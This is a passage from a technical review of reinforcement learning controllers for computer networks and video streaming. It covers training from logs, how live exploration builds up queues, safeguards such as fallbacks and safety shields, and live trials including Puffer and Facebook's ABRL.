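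Agarwal and colleagues say that Mowgli learns to imitate GCC where the log has too few examples. But the penalty that encourages this applies only during training, to states in the log, so nothing makes the running controller imitate GCC in a state the log never contained. Baseline bootstrapping avoids this problem only if the old policy stays available to take over in such states.

In real test calls over 4G in four US cities, Mowgli again had higher bitrates than GCC, by 2 to 21 per cent in the two cities that had supplied no training data. Freezes were too rare in the 120 calls per controller to show a difference, so the evidence for the large reduction in freezes comes only from emulation.

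### Recorded throughput is not a property of the path

Engineers also use recordings to test controllers before deployment. For video streaming, they usually take the throughput of each chunk in a past session and calculate how long the chunk chosen by a new controller would have taken to download at that throughput. This assumes that the old controller's choices did not affect the throughput, but they can, because a connection needs time to reach full speed and a small chunk may finish downloading before it does.

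Suppose a connection over a 10 Mbps path delivers 15 kilobytes in the first 0.1 seconds of each download, then doubles the amount every 0.1 seconds until it reaches the path's limit of 125 kilobytes per 0.1 seconds. A chunk of 105 kilobytes takes 0.3 seconds, so the log records 2.8 Mbps. A chunk of 475 kilobytes takes 0.6 seconds, which is 6.3 Mbps. If the old controller chose the small chunk and the new one would choose the large one, replaying the logged 2.8 Mbps predicts that the large chunk takes 1.36 seconds, more than twice the true time. Replay would therefore predict stalls that never happen and make a cautious controller look better than it is. A controller trained in such a simulator could learn to avoid high bitrates for the same reason.

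Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, correct this bias with data from Puffer, a research streaming service that assigns each session one of several controllers at random. Each controller's users therefore have, on average, the same mixture of network paths. CausalSim uses one neural network to estimate each path's hidden condition from the chosen chunk and its measured throughput. A second network is trained to predict from this estimate which controller was in use. If it predicts better than chance, the estimate still contains traces of the controller's choices, so training adjusts the first network until the predictions are no better than chance. A third network then predicts what would happen on the same path with a different choice.

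Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 sessions from five controllers. They removed one controller's records, predicted its results from the others' sessions, and compared the predictions with what its users had experienced. CausalSim's error in the share of time spent stalled was 2 to 28 per cent, compared with 49 to 68 per cent for ordinary replay and 29 to 187 per cent for a neural network trained without the correction. The correction made little difference when two controllers acted alike, and CausalSim ranked two closely matched controllers in the wrong order.

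Alomar and colleagues tested in a deployment whether CausalSim's correction could change an operator's decision. They used CausalSim to retune BOLA1, a conventional streaming controller that had stalled often on Puffer. Ordinary replay predicted that the new version would stall 1.34 times as much as the buffer-based rule. CausalSim predicted 0.63 times as much, and the measured figure for real users was 0.70. CausalSim's estimate may have been so close partly by luck, because the network population had changed since the original recordings, but replay was wrong about which controller would stall less.

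CausalSim needs records from a randomised trial of several controllers, which an operator with one controller does not have. It also assumes that a controller's choices do not alter hidden conditions, including competing traffic. If a competing Cubic sender slows down because a video player requests larger chunks, this assumption is false, so CausalSim cannot measure side effects on that sender.

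### What passes from the log to the new controller

Logs from a real network can show effects that a simulator omits, such as the throughput lost during handovers. The log must contain enough handovers for the learner to account for this loss, and it must record signalling separately if signalling matters. Sage's log came from an emulator and the antenna study's from a simulator, so both could lack effects that the emulator or simulator didn't model.

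Recorded data do not correct a wrong reward, such as one that counts bitrate in place of visible quality. But if the log contains the raw measurements that the corrected reward needs, engineers can recalculate every reward and retrain without another experiment. Sage's penalty for unfair sharing, for example, requires the flow's fair share, which Yen and colleagues knew because they had set the emulated link's capacity and the number of senders. An ordinary server log contains neither. Mowgli's reward uses only the call's own throughput, delay and loss, and has no term for harm to other traffic.

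Network conditions can also change after the recording. Mowgli is designed to monitor new logs for such changes and then retrain, but users have already experienced the new conditions by the time they appear in the logs. Deploying a new policy can also change the conditions. In a log of antenna tilts, each cell's interference reflects neighbours that followed the old policy, so it changes when the operator replaces the policy everywhere. Vannella and colleagues' simulation included this effect because all 21 cells used the new policy. Mowgli's emulated tests ran one call over each link, so they did not cover several Mowgli calls competing for an office connection whose logs contain only GCC calls.

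## Experiments with learning on a running network

A log contains little information about actions that the old controller never tried, so an operator may want a new controller to keep learning while it runs the network. The actions it tries then affect users directly, and if they lengthen a queue, the harm can last long after the controller stops trying them. The experiments described here all used simulated networks, although one replayed traffic recorded from a production service.

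### How a backlog outlasts the mistakes

Suppose a server receives 0.8 jobs per step on average. The right action serves 1 job per step and the wrong one serves 0.5. A learner that chooses between them at random serves 0.75 on average, so the backlog grows by 0.05 jobs per step and reaches 500 after 10,000 steps. If the learner then takes the right action every time, the backlog shrinks by 0.2 jobs per step and clears after another 2,500 steps. The 10,000 jobs that arrive over the whole period wait about 310 steps each on average.

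A queue with more spare capacity leaves more room for exploration. With 0.8 arrivals per step, the backlog stays bounded as long as fewer than 40 per cent of actions are wrong. With 0.95 arrivals, the limit is 10 per cent. A learner that acts at random in one step out of four takes the wrong action 12.5 per cent of the time. This would do little harm during quiet hours, but the queue would grow throughout busy periods.

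### Why ordinary learners let queues grow

Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, found that a learner rewarded for keeping queues short often does not discover all this for itself. In their simplest network, one server chooses at each step which of two queues to serve. A job joins the first queue with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1. The server completes a waiting job with probability 0.3 if it picks the first queue and 0.8 if it picks the second.

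To keep up, the server must spend about 67 per cent of its steps on the first queue (0.2/0.3) and 12.5 per cent on the second, or 79 per cent in total. If it chooses between them at random, the first queue gets only half the steps and grows by 0.05 jobs per step, as in the invented example.

Pavse and colleagues trained a controller with PPO, the algorithm behind the O-RAN agents in the *PandORA* table. The penalty at each step was the number of jobs waiting, and nobody reset the network after a mistake. About 40 per cent of the controller's actions served an empty queue, and the other 60 per cent were too few to stop the backlog from growing.

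One cause is noise. Suppose only the first queue has jobs. The server should pick that queue, but the attempt to serve it usually fails, and new jobs may arrive in the same step. With this choice, the total number of jobs waiting falls in about 22 per cent of steps and rises in about 20 per cent. If the server picks the empty queue instead, the total never falls, and it rises in 28 per cent of steps. The learner has to detect this difference from a cost that mainly reflects how long the queue already was. With 1,000 jobs waiting, the next cost is between 999 and 1,002 whichever queue the server picks.

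The other cause is that a growing queue keeps producing unfamiliar states. A neural network trained on queues of ten jobs may have to act on queues of 10,000, where its estimates are unreliable. Its bad choices then lengthen the queue further.

Pavse and colleagues' remedy, STOP, changes both the cost and the network's inputs. The new cost is

*c*(*s*′) + ℓ(*s*′) − ℓ(*s*)

where *s* and *s*′ are the queue lengths before and after the action, *c* is the number of jobs waiting, and ℓ is, for example, the sum of the squared queue lengths. If a single queue of 100 grows to 101, the extra term is 10,201 − 10,000 = 201. If it shrinks to 99, the term is −199. The two outcomes differ by 2 under the original cost and by 402 under the new one. Before any training had taken place, the change raised the estimated disadvantage of serving an empty queue from 0.09 to 0.25 on a normalised scale.

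Changing a reward can make it misspecified, but Pavse and colleagues prove that the same policies are optimal with and without the extra terms under a mild condition, which is that every optimal policy keeps ℓ bounded on average. The extra terms add up to the last value of ℓ minus the first, because each step subtracts what the previous step added. If ℓ stays bounded on average, this difference divided by the number of steps shrinks to zero over a long run.

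STOP also compresses the queue lengths before they enter the neural network, typically by taking a logarithm. Queues of 10 and 10,000 become inputs of about 2.4 and 9.2, so the input for a very long queue differs less from those the neural network has trained on.

Ordinary PPO was unstable in every test. STOP matched or beat MaxWeight in four of the six main settings. MaxWeight is a conventional rule that requires the service rates as input. With STOP, the two-queue network had 20 or fewer jobs waiting 95 per cent of the time. Compressing the inputs without changing the cost did not stabilise the queues.

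Every method, including MaxWeight, failed in one setting. The listed rates show that jobs only one server can process arrive at 0.8 per unit of time, the same rate at which that server completes them. Unless the separate load factor of 0.95 also reduces the arrivals, the server had no spare capacity and no policy could have kept the queue bounded.

STOP depends on engineers choosing a suitable ℓ. Pavse and colleagues tried seven powers of the queue length as ℓ. The cube worked reasonably well in all settings, but the first and fifth powers worked well in only two or three. An operator would have to choose before seeing such results. The learner also starts from a random policy, and STOP does nothing to limit the damage before the policy improves.

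### A fallback that drains the queue

A fallback policy can limit that damage by taking over when the system is in trouble. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, tested one in a simulated proxy that passes web requests to ten servers. The requests followed traces from a production cluster. In the simulation, one job in ten takes ten times as long as normal. If no answer arrives within a timeout, the proxy can *hedge* by sending a duplicate to another server and using whichever answer comes first.

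A short timeout speeds up more slow jobs but creates more work. Every half second, the learner picks one of six timeouts, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns hedging off. Its reward is the negative of the 95th-percentile latency, which one job in 20 exceeds.

Exploration can keep this system's queues growing. Once the queues are so long that every job takes more than 300 milliseconds, choosing any of the six timeouts duplicates every job. Suppose the original jobs use 60 per cent of the servers' capacity. If every copy runs to completion, the duplicates raise this to 120 per cent, so six of the seven actions lengthen the queues. A learner that picks actions at random turns hedging off one time in seven, and the load still averages 111 per cent of capacity. As the queues grow, the learner keeps reaching new states and never spends long enough in any of them to learn to turn hedging off. Hamadanian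 and colleagues found that, without a fallback, the learner occasionally failed completely and the queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs.

Hamadanian and colleagues' fallback turns hedging off when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control to the learning controller once every queue is below 3. Without the fallback, latency during learning could reach ten times the worst latency with it. They credit the idea to *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, a 2019 paper by Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues.

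The fallback also makes learning easier, because it keeps returning the system to short queues, where the learner accumulates experience. But it works only if the proxy can observe every queue and the servers can handle the traffic without duplicates, and engineers must know both in advance. Neither condition is assured for a congestion controller, since other senders may be filling the queue.

For video streaming, Hamadanian and colleagues give the learner control gradually. At first it chooses bitrates only when the player has plenty of video in its buffer, and a buffer-based rule chooses the rest. The buffer level required for the learner to take control then falls to zero during training. This alone would give the learner no experience of nearly empty buffers, so the system shows it a false buffer level, drawn at random between zero and the true level. The system then updates the false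 level as a real buffer would change.

For example, a player with 16 seconds of video might report only 3 seconds. If the learner then picks a chunk that takes 5 seconds to download, the system records a 2-second stall, but the viewer still has 11 seconds left and notices nothing. Without the safeguard, stalls early in training were as long as the video. The safeguard prevented this without reducing the learner's final performance. The method works because a simple formula predicts how a buffer fills and drains, but engineers have no such formula for how other senders would react to a queue that exists only in the learner's input.

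### Learning again when traffic changes

A controller that stops exploring after its first training period may fail when the traffic changes. Hamadanian and colleagues switched the proxy between three recorded workloads, and a learner that explored only during the first was unprepared for the others. Exploring a little all the time produced poor policies and was difficult to tune. The learner needed roughly 730,000 decisions to learn one workload, or about four days at two per second.

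Exploring once for each new kind of workload gave better results. A detector classifies the traffic by the arrival rate and size of jobs, and each class has its own neural network. A single neural network trained on one workload after another tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. If it forgets a morning workload by the next morning, it has to explore again, and users have to put up with that exploration again.

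On a day-long trace that changed slowly, the system with separate networks had tail latencies 22 per cent lower on average than a single network that kept training. Both versions had the fallback, so it did not account for the gain. The method assumes that engineers can name the features that distinguish one workload from another. It still worked with a detector that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, but a general-purpose detector, based on changes in how the system responded to actions, failed on the recorded traffic.

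### Checking actions before they take effect

The proxy's fallback starts only after the queues are long. A *safety shield*, like the one for communicating drones, can replace an action before it takes effect. Unlike REGUARD's rules, which are for a fixed controller, the shield has to work with a policy that changes while running.

Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues built two shields at Ericsson and tested them on a simulated network of 21 cells (*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, 2020). Dinh, Pham and Leguay built one at Huawei for companies that split traffic between a private line and the internet (*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions*, 2024). A control barrier function is a quantity that stays non-negative while a system is safe, and the controller may take only actions that keep it non-negative. In this shield, that means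 keeping every link at or below its capacity.

| Safeguard | Condition checked | Action substituted | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt shield with predictions | The learner's tilt has the best predicted coverage, capacity and interference | The trusted controller's tilt | Slightly slower learning, with no figure given |
| Tilt shield with gradual handover | Average reward has not fallen since the last comparison | The trusted controller's tilt, with a probability that falls over time | Slightly slower learning, with no figure given |
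| Load-balancing barrier | No link carries more than its capacity | The nearest permitted split found, or the one with the lowest peak load | Under 0.1 seconds per decision on a graphics processor, over 11 on an ordinary one |

An unrestricted tilt learner at first performed much worse than the trusted rules, especially on coverage. With either shield, the learner performed about as well as the rules from the start and later outperformed them in most cases. The first shield's predictions come from a neural network trained on data from the same simulator, which makes the test easier than a real deployment, but Aumayr and colleagues report that a version trained on records from a real network worked about as well.

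The second shield offers weaker protection because it never checks the action itself. It starts with a probability near 1 of using the trusted controller. After every two episodes, it lowers that probability by 0.1 if the average reward is at least as high as in the previous two, and it never raises the probability again. Even if the learner did not improve at all, random variation would produce a higher average about half the time, so the learner would gain full control after about 20 comparisons, or 40 episodes.

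Both tilt shields depend on having a trusted controller that is good enough. The learners also used a discount factor of zero, so they did not account for delayed effects. Neither shield would detect an action that looks good at first but causes trouble several steps later, as a sender's burst of packets can.

Dinh and colleagues tested their barrier on a simulated network with a headquarters and three branches. Each private line has a capacity of 6 Mbps and each internet link 15 Mbps. When a proposed traffic split would overload a link, the barrier tries up to 20,000 random changes to the split, each moving a share by at most 30 percentage points. Suppose a tunnel between two sites carries 10 Mbps of traffic and no other traffic uses its two links. If the learner sends 70 per cent over the private line, the load is 7 Mbps, which exceeds the line's capacity, so the barrier lowers the share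 to just under 60 per cent.

The correction prevents an overload but not a long delay. In this simulation, a link's queueing delay is proportional to 1/(capacity − load), so 5.9 Mbps on the private line causes ten times the delay of 5 Mbps. With the learning algorithm DDPG, the guarded controller stayed within capacity, but delay had many sharp peaks when traffic was heavy. With PPO, delay stayed close to the optimum, without such peaks.

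The search can also miss a safe action. If the tunnel carries 20 Mbps and the learner sends all of it over the 6 Mbps private line, the safe share for that line is between 25 and 30 per cent. The search cannot go below 70 per cent, which puts 14 Mbps on the line. Dinh and colleagues claim full safety guarantees for the system, but they describe the individual action as only "quasi-guaranteed" to be safe. In the tests, the best version of the search, combined with PPO, rejected no traffic during learning.

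Without the barrier, exploration caused overloads early in training, and DDPG caused another severe one about three-quarters of the way through. An operator who had removed a safeguard after an uneventful first half would have been exposed to that later overload. After training, both controllers without the barrier stayed within capacity on test traffic similar to the training traffic.

This barrier needs a graphics processor because a decision every 11 seconds would be too slow for a network that reports its state every second. It also needs data on each link's capacity and each tunnel's traffic. A company can usually look up the capacity of its private line, but the usable capacity of an internet path changes with other people's traffic, and the barrier checks only the company's own load.

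### When too little exploration does harm

Never exploring could be worse than choosing at random in the earlier queue, even though it looks like the safest policy. Suppose the learner initially estimates that the wrong action serves 0.5 jobs per step and the right one serves 0.4, when the right one actually serves 1. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tests the right one. The backlog grows by 0.3 jobs per step and reaches 3,000 after 10,000 steps, six times as many as under random choice.

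van Kempen, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive SED for heterogeneous load balancing*, measured a milder version of this failure. A dispatcher sends each customer to one of two servers without knowing how fast they are. It aims to follow a rule called Shortest Expected Delay, which picks the server with the smaller value of

(*q* + 1)/μ

where *q* is the number of customers already at the server and μ is its service rate. A *greedy* dispatcher uses its current estimates of μ and updates them whenever a server finishes a job.

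In one test, an average of one customer arrived per unit of time, and the two servers could process averages of 5 and 10. The greedy dispatcher initially estimated the servers' rates as 5 and 0.1, so it would try the faster server only after 50 customers had collected at the slower one. The low load kept the system stable, but it also meant that such a long queue almost never formed, so the dispatcher didn't correct its estimate. Customers spent an average of 0.25 units of time in the system. Sending everyone to the faster server would have cut this to about 0.11.

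Van Kempen and colleagues propose LASED, an algorithm that forces the dispatcher to try both servers. It divides time into episodes that end when the system is empty. At the start of episode *k*, it checks whether each server has completed at least ln(*k* + 1)⁴ jobs, rounded up, and sends extra jobs if either has not. The requirement rises only from 454 jobs at the 100th episode to 7,197 at the 10,000th, so forced exploration becomes rarer over time. They prove that the expected number of decisions that differ from the ideal rule stays finite however long the system runs. The proof assumes standard kinds of random arrivals and service times, enough total capacity, and known limits on the service rates.

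In many other tests the greedy dispatcher did better. With two equally fast servers and one initial estimate ten times too high, it made fewer wrong decisions than LASED at 30, 60 and 90 per cent load, and its advantage increased with load. As queues grow, the greedy dispatcher sends customers to the server with the worse estimate, and the resulting measurements correct the estimates. LASED learns only between episodes, which become very long when the system is busy. Forced exploration helped when the servers were equally fast, the initial estimates were far apart and the load was only 10 per cent, which is low enough that a few badly routed customers do little harm.

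Bad estimates can waste more capacity when servers suit different kinds of work. In *Blind GB-PANDAS*, Yekkehkhany and Nagi (2019) study a scheduler that starts without knowing how often tasks arrive or how fast each server processes each type. It estimates the speeds while running and sometimes routes tasks to improve those estimates. Otherwise, it divides each server's backlog, measured in processing time, by the server's estimated speed for the new task and picks the server with the smallest result. For example, it picks a server with 6 seconds of work and an estimated speed of 2 over one with 4 seconds of work and an estimated speed of 1, because 6/2 is less than 4/1.

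Yekkehkhany and Nagi prove that this combination keeps the queues from growing without limit whenever the servers have enough capacity, provided that service times and the number of arrivals per step are bounded. They do not prove that the queues would grow without limit if the scheduler did not explore. In simulations at high load, the scheduler completed tasks much sooner than three conventional schedulers. Two of those used the same exploration scheme, so their slower results reflect their scheduling rules rather than the value of exploration.

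## Trials with live users and reports from operating networks

Video streaming suits live trials because a bad decision usually causes only a few seconds of stalling or a blurred picture for one viewer. Puffer, the service whose records Alomar and colleagues used for CausalSim, was built for such trials. Yan, Ayers and colleagues used it in 2019 to compare Pensieve with the buffer-based rule and three other controllers (*Learning in situ*, 2020).

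### Five controllers, assigned at random

Stanford University researchers run Puffer, a free service that streams American television channels. In the 2019 trial, Puffer assigned each visit, or session, to a controller at random and did not tell the viewer which one. A session could include several streams, because changing the channel started a new stream. Every controller chose from the same ten versions of each two-second chunk of video, and BBR set the sending rate for all of them. Because assignment was random, differences in the results come from the controllers or from chance.

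The trial ran for about eight months. The five controllers' counts in Yan (2020), *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, add up to 1,467,050 streams. The researchers excluded 829,861 of these, nearly all because the viewer had watched for less than four seconds. The exclusions removed 56 or 57 per cent of each controller's streams, which suggests that they did not hide a controller that drove viewers away immediately. The analysis covers the remaining 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing.

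Two of the controllers use *model predictive control* (MPC), which predicts how quickly the next few chunks will arrive and picks the sequence of versions with the best expected score. Plain MPC predicts from the last five throughput measurements, and Robust MPC is more cautious. Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, plans the same way but predicts with a neural network trained on Puffer's records. Pensieve is the only controller trained by reinforcement learning, and its training took place in a simulator.

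The table gives picture quality as structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the compressed picture with the original. The scale is logarithmic, and higher values are better.

| Controller | Streams | Time stalled (%) | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) | Average time on site (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 132,621 | 0.13 | 16.64 | 0.74 | 33.6 |
| MPC | 128,355 | 0.22 | 16.61 | 0.79 | 30.8 |
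| Buffer-based rule | 124,878 | 0.19 | 16.56 | 1.11 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 124,804 | 0.17 | 16.26 | 1.05 | 31.6 |
| Robust MPC | 126,531 | 0.12 | 16.01 | 0.98 | 31.0 |

Pensieve stalled for about 6.1 seconds per hour, compared with 6.8 for the buffer-based rule, but its picture quality was 0.30 dB lower. The difference in stalls is smaller than the trial's margin of error, so it may be due to chance. The loss of quality was also modest. It was half the difference between Fugu and Robust MPC, which Yan doubts viewers could see in any single chunk. Pensieve's viewers stayed half a minute less on average than the buffer-based rule's viewers, but each average has a margin of error of 0.8 minutes.

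Pensieve's designers had reported that it beat the buffer-based rule and both versions of MPC, in emulation and in tests on real networks. Pensieve did not show that advantage in the live trial. When Yan and colleagues ran the controllers in an emulator similar to the one Pensieve's designers had used, Pensieve again stalled least.

### Wrong reward or wrong simulator

Pensieve's reward measures quality by bitrate, while the trial measured the quality of the picture itself. Suppose a connection can carry one of two chunks at 5 Mbps and the other only at 3 Mbps. One chunk shows a studio interview, with a quality of 17.0 dB at 3 Mbps and 17.2 dB at 5 Mbps. The other shows a football match, with a quality of 13 dB at 3 Mbps and 16 dB at 5 Mbps. The bitrates add up to 8 Mbps either way, so Pensieve's reward doesn't favor giving the match the higher bitrate. Yet doing so raises the average quality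 to 16.5 dB, compared with 15.1 dB for the other choice.

The live results fit this explanation. Pensieve had the second-highest average bitrate of the five controllers but only the fourth-best picture quality, and it used more data than Fugu but delivered a worse picture. Unlike Pensieve, the other four controllers also received the SSIM of every version of the coming chunks. Yan and colleagues could not modify Pensieve to optimise SSIM, and they accept that a version that did might perform better.

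The simulator may also have hurt Pensieve's performance. Pensieve learned from recordings of American broadband and Norwegian networks, whose throughputs differed markedly from those on Puffer. In January 2020, Yan and colleagues therefore added a version of Pensieve trained on recordings from Puffer. In a trial of 244,028 streams divided among four controllers, the retrained version did somewhat better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer-based rule and Fugu.

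Given this result, unrepresentative recordings are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but the simulator may still have contributed. Retraining changed only the recordings. The simulator still replayed throughput as if it did not depend on the chosen chunk, and the reward still counted bitrate.

An experiment with Fugu separates the effect of the training environment from that of the objective more clearly. Yan and colleagues trained a second version of Fugu in the emulator, with the same planning method and SSIM-based objective, and tested it on live viewers in early 2019. It performed worse than every other controller in the test, and they call its performance "horrible". However, Fugu's neural network only predicts how long chunks will take to arrive, so the result does not show how much training in the same emulator would harm a reinforcement learner.

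Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu on live records every day, then compared it with versions up to 11 months old over a total of 10.7 years of viewing. They found no benefit from the daily retraining. Puffer's audience may have changed little in that time, and another service's might change faster.

### What a year of viewing cannot detect

Only 4 per cent of streams in the 2019 trial stalled. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14 per cent of viewing time but 83 per cent of stalls, so a few viewers with very poor connections can noticeably change a controller's average. To estimate the effect of chance, Yan and colleagues repeatedly drew streams at random from the recorded results and recalculated the share of time stalled. With at least 2.5 years of viewing per controller, the 95 per cent margin of error was between 13 and 21 per cent of the average.

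Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so one year of viewing per controller would give margins of about 21 to 33 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that even a year of data could not reliably distinguish a 20 per cent reduction in stalling from chance. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3 to 25 per cent from recorded traces or from live tests that lasted hours or days.

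In the same paper, they estimate that about two years of data is enough to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15 per cent. This seems optimistic given the margins above, although they don't say which measure of performance they mean.

For the same reason, a trial could fail to detect that one controller stalls 20 per cent more than its rival. Reducing a typical margin of error from 15 per cent to 5 per cent would take nine times as much data, or about 23 years of viewing per controller. Collecting that much would take two years with five controllers sharing Puffer's load of about 60 simultaneous streams.

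Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a fault freezes one stream in 10,000 for five minutes. In a trial of Pensieve's size, about 12 viewers would encounter it, and their streams would stall for about an hour in total. Pensieve's viewers already had roughly 37 hours of stalls, so the fault would add less than 3 per cent. It might not stand out in the individual records either, because a bad connection can also freeze a stream for five minutes.

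Noise on this scale also makes it hard to train a reinforcement learner on live viewers, because the learner has to change its actions slightly and detect the effect on its reward. Yan and colleagues think such learning would be extremely slow on Puffer unless many more viewers took part.

### Gelato's success on the same service

Gelato, a later controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, clearly outperformed the buffer-based rule on Puffer. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained it with Plume, a method for choosing which recordings a learner sees. They argue that earlier learners had too little practice on difficult connections. Low-bandwidth recordings made up less than 20 per cent of Puffer's data over eight months.

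Plume calculates many statistics for each recording, keeps those that best distinguish groups of similar recordings, and uses them to sort the recordings into groups. In the version that Patel and colleagues tested live, training draws equally often from every group. If 90 per cent of recordings come from fast connections and 10 per cent from slow ones, random selection gives the learner a slow connection one time in ten. Drawing equally from a fast group and a slow group raises this to one time in two.

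According to the preprint *Plume*, Gelato's reward also differs from Pensieve's in using SSIM instead of bitrate, with Fugu's weights for stalls and changes in quality. Gelato receives more information than Pensieve, including a longer history of stalls and the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks. Its neural network has 76 per cent fewer parameters.

Training compresses each reward *r* to keep extreme values from dominating:

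sign(*r*) × (√(|*r*| + 1) − 1) + 0.01*r*

Compressing the reward is meant only to steady training, but it can also change the objective. Fugu's weights subtract 100 points per second of stalling. Leaving picture quality aside, a one-second stall becomes −10.05 after compression and a ten-second stall becomes −40.6. Ten separate one-second stalls therefore lose 100.5 points, more than one ten-second stall, although the original penalty is the same for both. The paper gives no evidence that viewers prefer one long stall to ten short ones.

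Patel and colleagues trained Gelato on 40,000 recordings from April and May 2021, then ran it on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. The 58.9 years of viewing they report cover all the controllers they compared, not only Gelato. They report more than 200,000 users in the preprint, more than 250,000 in slides from a talk, and more than 280,000 in the published paper. In the slides, they also give the trial's length as eight months instead of a year.

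The table compares Gelato trained with Plume against three other controllers. The Fugu version is from February 2019, and BOLA is the conventional controller that Alomar and colleagues retuned with CausalSim.

| Compared with | Change in stalls | Change in picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | −81% | +0.15 |
| Fugu | −78% | +0.12 |
| Retuned BOLA | −75% | +0.28 |

Reductions this large far exceed the differences that chance could explain in the 2019 trial. Gelato's main drawback was less steady quality, which varied by 0.77 dB, compared with 0.53 dB for Fugu and 0.67 dB for the retuned BOLA.

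A second version of Gelato, trained on randomly selected recordings instead of Plume's balanced selection, stalled 45 per cent less than the retuned BOLA and improved picture quality by 0.27 dB. Plume therefore removed more than half of the remaining stalls but accounted for almost none of the improvement in quality.

No live test separated the effect of Gelato's new reward from the effects of its new inputs and neural network, so its success does not show which of Pensieve's faults mattered most. Gelato trained on replayed recordings and ran for a year without retraining, which is evidence against the view that such training must fail on real networks. However, Patel and colleagues chose the best of four training runs for the live test, and both the recordings and the viewers came from Puffer. Puffer sends video across the whole country from a single server at Stanford, whereas commercial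 services usually place servers near their viewers.

### Facebook's trial

Facebook tested a reinforcement learning controller called ABRL on its commercial video service. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained it in a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 recordings from the service. The reward for each chunk had the form

*w*₁*b*^*p* − *w*₂*d*^*q*

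where *b* is the bitrate and *d* the time stalled, with a further term that applied whenever a stall occurred. The engineers wanted to beat the existing controller on both bitrate and stalls, but this goal did not tell them what the three weights and two exponents should be.

Mao and colleagues searched for suitable values by *Bayesian optimisation*. They trained controllers with 64 random settings and measured each one's bitrate and stalls in the simulator. A statistical model then predicted the results of untried settings and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, which guided the choice of settings to try next. The aim was to raise quality without increasing stalling by more than 5 per cent. Within three rounds, they had found several settings that improved both measures. For the live trial, they picked from the settings that reduced stalls most.

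This method can correct badly chosen weights, but it measures the results in a simulator. It also uses bitrate as its measure of quality, so it would not have corrected the fault in Pensieve's reward.

The neural network never ran on viewers' computers. Its decisions were close to a straight-line formula, so Mao and colleagues fitted one:

target bitrate = *a* × predicted bandwidth + *b* × video in the buffer + *c*

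*a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers, and the player picks the highest available bitrate below the target. If the target is 2.3 Mbps and the video comes in versions of 1, 2 and 4 Mbps, it picks 2. In simulation, average stalling was 0.8 per cent higher with the formula than with the neural network, and stalling at the 95th percentile was 8.9 per cent higher. Mao and colleagues accepted the extra stalling so that engineers could understand and check the rule before deploying it. A linear rule trained directly had performed worse than the existing controller.

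The trial lasted a week and covered more than 30 million viewing sessions worldwide. Average bitrate rose by 1.6 per cent, stalls fell by 0.4 per cent and viewing time rose by 0.2 per cent. On connections slower than 500 kbps, bitrate rose by 5.9 per cent and stalls fell by 2.4 per cent. The bitrate gain on each day of the trial was larger than chance could readily explain, but Yan and colleagues describe the overall reduction in stalls as no larger than statistical noise.

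The results come from a service that people used every day, which makes them more relevant to operators than those of a university trial. But the trial included only web video, mostly on well-connected computers. It also tested a fixed formula derived from a learned controller, so it provides little evidence about the risks of running a neural network or of letting one keep learning while in service.

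### Effects that the trials did not measure

The published results of these trials cover only the viewer's own video. If a controller's larger chunks delayed a video call on the same household connection, the delay would not appear in the figures for stalls or picture quality. BBR set the sending rate for the streaming controllers on Puffer, so their results cannot show how a learned congestion controller would affect other traffic.

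Researchers have tested congestion controllers on the real internet, but with artificial traffic. Yan's thesis describes Pantheon, a Stanford platform that sent test flows between computers in several countries. Competing flows always used the same controller, so the tests could not show whether a learned sender took bandwidth from Cubic. Yan and his collaborators adjusted emulators to match individual internet paths, but the emulated throughput and delay differed from the real figures by 17 per cent on average.

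### Reports from operators and equipment makers

*Deep reinforcement learning for RAN optimization and control*, with most of its authors at AT&T Labs, gives the clearest account of a mobile operator's experience with learning on real equipment, although the trial took place in a laboratory. The controller managed a commercial base station that served four phones in a room shielded from outside signals. Every minute, it chose one of the manufacturer's five scheduling options, which ranged from equal rates for all phones to the highest throughput for the phone with the best signal. The manufacturer did not disclose how the options worked, so the researchers could not build a reliable simulator and trained the controller on the base station itself.

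The controller began by choosing at random and gradually reduced its random choices to one in ten. It did worse than the best fixed option at first but better later. The early results are direct evidence that exploration degrades service on real equipment, though the test covered only four phones with computer-generated traffic. For commercial networks, the paper suggests deploying a trained controller without further learning, expanding from one region to others, or prohibiting options engineers know to be risky.

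NVIDIA's RL-CC also ran on real equipment, but the tests used benchmark traffic rather than customers' data. Neither study shows how widely operators now use reinforcement learning.

Pensieve's lower picture quality is the clearest harm involving reinforcement learning that has been documented with live users. The AT&T paper and Yan warn of more serious harms, but neither describes an actual outage of the kind they warn about. The AT&T paper warns of a catastrophic collapse in performance, and Yan warns that a congestion controller that floods a network even occasionally could cause it to collapse and take down other services.

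None of the studies discussed so far documents an outage on an operating network attributed to reinforcement learning. Operators' incident records would be a better place to look than research papers, but operators have little incentive to publicise the failure of an experimental controller and may withdraw it before customers complain. They might also report the cause of an outage as a configuration change or an overload without mentioning which program made the change. Harm from a sender that takes more than its share of bandwidth is even less likely to appear in such a report, since the people affected would notice only a slow connection.

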